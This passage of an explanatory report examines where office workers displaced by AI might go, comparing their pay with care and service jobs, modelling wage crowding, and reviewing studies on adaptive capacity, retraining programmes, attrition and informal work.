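| Median hourly pay, May 2025 | $24.36 | $15.81 | $17.21 |
| Pay for a full-time year | $50,670 | about $32,900 | about $35,800 |
| Share of the day spent standing | 18% | 93% | 65% |
| Workers who can choose to sit or stand | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Workers who have to crouch, kneel or stoop | 21% | 77% | 97% |
| Workers whose schedule varies | Usually regular weekdays, according to Kinder | 89% | 67% |
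| Projected change in jobs, 2025 to 2035 | −85,600 | −200,600 | +847,300 |

A bookkeeper who became a home care aide would lose 29% of her hourly pay. If she could get only 25 hours of work a week, she would earn about $22,400 a year, less than half her old salary. Cashier work isn't a promising alternative, since the number of cashiers is falling too.

Bookkeepers also have better chances of promotion. Kinder says they can move up through experience instead of a degree. But according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, some become accountants, who earn a median of $83,680, only with more education as well as experience.

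Bookkeeping is a favourable example for Kinder's argument because it pays better than most clerical work. The median wage is $22.81 an hour for all office and administrative workers and $18.27 for receptionists. A receptionist who became a home care aide would lose about 6% of her hourly pay, so the physical strain might matter more to her than the money.

### How newcomers lower pay

These comparisons assume that pay in the new job stays the same when displaced office workers arrive. If many people apply for the same jobs, which economists call crowding, employers can fill them for less, and people who already do the work lose pay too.

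How far pay falls depends on three numbers. Let *n* be the number of newcomers as a share of the existing workforce. Let *g* be the growth in the number of workers employers would hire at today's pay. And let *e* be the elasticity of labour demand, so that employers hire about *e* percent more workers when pay falls by 1%. Then

new pay = old pay × [(1 + g) / (1 + n)] to the power of 1/e

Suppose 10% of office and administrative workers move into in-person service jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 17.75 million of them (fewer than Kinder, partly because it leaves out the self-employed), so 1.78 million people would move. Four groups of occupations could take them in:

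- preparing and serving food (13.7 million jobs)
- health care support, which includes home care (7.9 million)
- cleaning and maintaining buildings and grounds (4.5 million)
- personal care, such as childcare and hairdressing (3.3 million)

Together these have 29.4 million jobs, so *n* is about 6%. The table shows how pay changes under two assumed values of *e*. The low value might fit care, where budgets and patient numbers largely determine staffing, and the high value might fit restaurants, if cheaper meals attract many more customers.

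| Growth in demand for workers (*g*) | Change in pay if *e* is 0.5 | Change in pay if *e* is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −11% | −3% |
| 3% | −6% | −1% |
| 6% | no change | no change |
| 10% | +8% | +2% |

Typical pay in these jobs is about $17.50 an hour. If demand did not grow, pay would fall by about $1.90 an hour in the first case and 50 cents in the second. In the first case, the resulting 31 million workers would earn less in total than the original 29 million did.

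Pay can't always fall this far. Some places have a minimum wage, and in publicly funded care the rate the government pays largely determines what agencies pay their workers. If pay can't fall and demand doesn't grow, employers add no jobs, and each office worker they hire takes a job that someone else would have had.

Crowding would be much worse if newcomers all chose the same occupation. There are about 519,000 childcare workers, so if 1% of office workers went into childcare, its workforce would grow by a third.

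### How well office workers could adapt

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) tries to measure which workers could cope best with losing their jobs. It scores 356 occupations on workers' easily accessible savings, the share of workers under 55, the population density of the places where they work, and how well their skills transfer to other jobs. Manning and Aguirre put the four scores on a common scale, average them with equal weights, and rank the occupations from 0 to 100 on the resulting measure, which they call adaptive capacity.

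Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. Marketing managers, for example, scored 100 for adaptive capacity, but general office clerks scored 22, and secretaries outside law, medicine and executive offices scored 14.

Manning and Aguirre found that 6.1 million workers were in both the quarter most exposed to AI and the quarter least able to adapt. About 86% of them are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a Brookings Institution summary by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026). This supports Kinder's concern about clerical workers but suggests that the most vulnerable group is much smaller than 19 million. Even if all 6.1 million worked in office support, they would be only about a third of its workers.

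The number depends on the method. Another version of the study, published as a book chapter, covers 300 occupations and finds only 3.3 million such workers. Occupational averages also hide large differences between people in the same job, such as whether a secretary has savings and a choice of employers nearby.

The measure of transferable skills is the most doubtful part if AI affects many office jobs at once. For each occupation, Manning and Aguirre calculated

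transferability = sum of (jobs × similarity × (1 + growth)) ÷ sum of (jobs × (1 + growth))

where the sums cover all possible destinations, and growth is the official ten-year forecast. A secretary's skills resemble those of other office workers, which raises her score. The official forecast is a 4% decline in office jobs, so on average they still count for 96% of their present number. If AI eliminated a third of them, her skills would be worth much less than the score suggests. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that their measure works best when one job disappears and related jobs don't.

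*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes occupations as a network in which people move between jobs with similar activities. Losing jobs at the centre could cut workers on one side off from jobs on the other. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's example, a receptionist moves into customer service, where the pay is only slightly better, and from there into human resources. If customer service jobs disappear, she may remain a receptionist.

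There is little data on where workers in exposed jobs actually go. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) examined whether the number of people entering and leaving occupations each month changed more where exposure to AI had risen more. For workers of all ages, most of the estimated changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The comparison separates people who changed occupation from those who stopped working, but it doesn't show which occupation they moved to, so it can't distinguish a payroll clerk who became an aide from one who became an office manager.

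### Age, health, licences and location

Nearly 40% of office and administrative workers are over 55, according to Kinder. Older workers find it harder to recover from losing a job. Manning and Aguirre cite research in which displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44. Older people are also less likely to retrain, move house or change occupation.

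The kind of job people find also matters. In another cited study, displaced workers who moved to more skilled jobs caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to less skilled jobs never did. A bookkeeper who becomes an aide or a waiter would probably be in the second group.

Some displaced office workers can't do the available work. Nearly all personal care aides have to crouch, kneel or stoop, and 45% have to drive. A 60-year-old bookkeeper with a bad back may meet every formal requirement and still be unable to lift a client.

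The easiest care jobs to enter are among the worst paid. Home care usually requires a high school diploma and short training on the job. Nursing assistants earn $20.32 an hour and medical assistants $21.97, both less than bookkeepers. Licensed practical nurses earn $30.96, but they need a licence, which usually takes about a year of training. Someone who trains for that year instead of working as a home care aide would give up about $35,800 in pay, then earn $28,600 a year more than an aide. Not counting tuition, she would recover the lost pay after about 15 months of full-time nursing. Retraining is therefore worthwhile even for many workers in their fifties, but only if they have savings or someone else's income to live on during the year of training.

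Location may be less of a barrier than it was for factory workers. Manning and Aguirre found that the share of workers with high exposure and low adaptive capacity ranged only from 2.4% to 6.9% across 927 urban areas. The highest shares were in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois. Old people need care in nearly every town, so a displaced clerk might not have to move to find a care job. But a small town offers fewer alternatives if she can't do that work.

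### Help for displaced workers

Kinder argues that American policy has overlooked clerical workers. Her main example is Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that offered retraining and income support. She says it was designed around manufacturing and excluded clerical workers even as their jobs disappeared.

The US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme covered job losses caused by foreign trade. From 2009 on, Congress at times opened it to service workers, so a clerk whose job moved abroad could sometimes qualify. A bookkeeper who lost her job to accounting software could not, and neither could a machinist replaced by a robot. The programme lost its authority to approve new groups of workers in 2022. Displaced office workers would therefore need a new programme, or a revived one that also covers automation.

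Apprenticeships, another common remedy, mostly go to men. Women make up 14% of registered apprentices, according to Kinder. Female apprentices most often train as nursing assistants, who earn about $40,000 a year, while male apprentices most often train as electricians, who earn about $68,000. Retraining could therefore lead many women into the same low-paid care jobs they would have found without it.

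Kinder hopes AI can also improve care work and is developing a home care pilot to test this. Better care jobs would help both displaced office workers and current care workers, but higher pay would usually require more public money.

### Why the change might be gentler

The strongest reason for optimism is that office jobs may disappear slowly enough that few people are laid off. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs, or 4%, between 2025 and 2035. About seven million of these workers are over 55 if Kinder's share is right, and many will retire in that time.

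In bookkeeping, for example, the bureau projects a loss of about 8,600 jobs a year, but also about 144,100 openings a year as people retire or change occupation. Employers could therefore reduce the workforce by leaving roughly one vacancy in 18 unfilled.

Attrition protects people who already have office jobs, but it doesn't prevent crowding in service work. If an employer doesn't replace a retiring receptionist, the young woman who would have got the job has to work somewhere else. If she becomes a waitress, she adds as much to the supply of waitresses as a dismissed receptionist who took the same job. When factories shrank, service employment grew mainly through people starting their careers, and much of the adjustment would probably happen that way again.

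The forecast is weak evidence that the decline will be slow, because the bureau assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace and says its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. At the forecast pace, office employment would take about 26 years to fall by 10%, or 1.8 million people. If all office jobs disappeared as quickly as customer service jobs did in the year to May 2025, the same fall would take just over two years. In-person services could take in that many people much more easily over 26 years than over two.

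Care employers also need more workers, and in the crowding formula unfilled posts have the same effect as growth in demand. If employers want 6% more workers than they can find at today's pay, the 1.8 million newcomers won't lower anyone's wages. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports the projected 847,300 new jobs for home care aides and says a large drop in immigration has contributed to slower job growth. Fewer immigrants could leave more openings for displaced office workers, but could also reduce demand for services, because immigrants are customers too.

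However, the projected increase in jobs doesn't imply a shortage of workers. The bureau assumes full employment in 2035, so its forecasts can't show a shortage or a surplus. Some care jobs are vacant because people with other choices don't want them at the current pay, and displaced clerks might take them only because they have lost those choices.

New kinds of work could offer better alternatives. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that official data record job losses sooner than job creation, because new jobs often come from new firms that take years to grow. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms together lost nearly a million. The paper also cites an estimate that about 60% of employment in 2018 was in job titles that didn't exist in 1940.

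In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden gain in AI efficiency reduces paid hours by 4.6% at first, but if the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of a percent and then recover. Employment data up to early 2026 show no relationship between exposure to language models and either job losses at existing firms or job creation at new ones. Esposito and Zhang admit that these data would fit their model equally well if AI had not yet affected employment.

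Their history is reassuring about the total number of jobs, but less so about whether a particular bookkeeper will find one. Job titles added between 2000 and 2018 accounted for only about 10% of labour in 2018, so new kinds of work grew slowly. Research they cite finds that this work is concentrated in densely populated places with many skilled workers. Manning and Aguirre found roughly the opposite for vulnerable office workers, whose shares were below the national average in San Jose, Seattle and San Francisco. New firms can also employ people in familiar jobs, but many of these could be the in-person jobs that displaced clerks would enter anyway.

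### Informal work in poorer countries

In poorer countries, many displaced office workers would probably turn to informal work, such as selling food in the street or doing odd jobs without a contract. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models this for Latin America, where informal workers make up close to half of all workers, and more than two-thirds in Bolivia, Peru and Honduras.

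Formal firms in the model use workers, machines and imported AI, while informal businesses use only workers. If AI mainly replaces formal workers, cheaper AI reduces formal firms' demand for labour, and more people move into informal work. If AI mainly makes formal workers more productive, formal employment grows instead.

Informal work resembles the crowded services in the American example because each additional worker produces less than the one before. A street with ten food stalls doesn't sell twice as much as a street with five. But the model also assumes that people can move freely between formal and informal jobs until both pay the same, so it can't show how much a dismissed clerk would lose. It describes how workers might move in response to cheaper AI, and no one has observed those moves.

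India has a few routes from exposed work into better jobs. Ravindran and colleagues give two examples: a government scheme that trains sanitation workers to operate cleaning robots, and a path for call-centre agents to become supervisors of AI voice agents. For most of the other work they studied, no such route exists yet. Even where one does, someone has to pay for the training and the worker's living costs until the new job starts. A call centre also needs far fewer supervisors than it needed agents.
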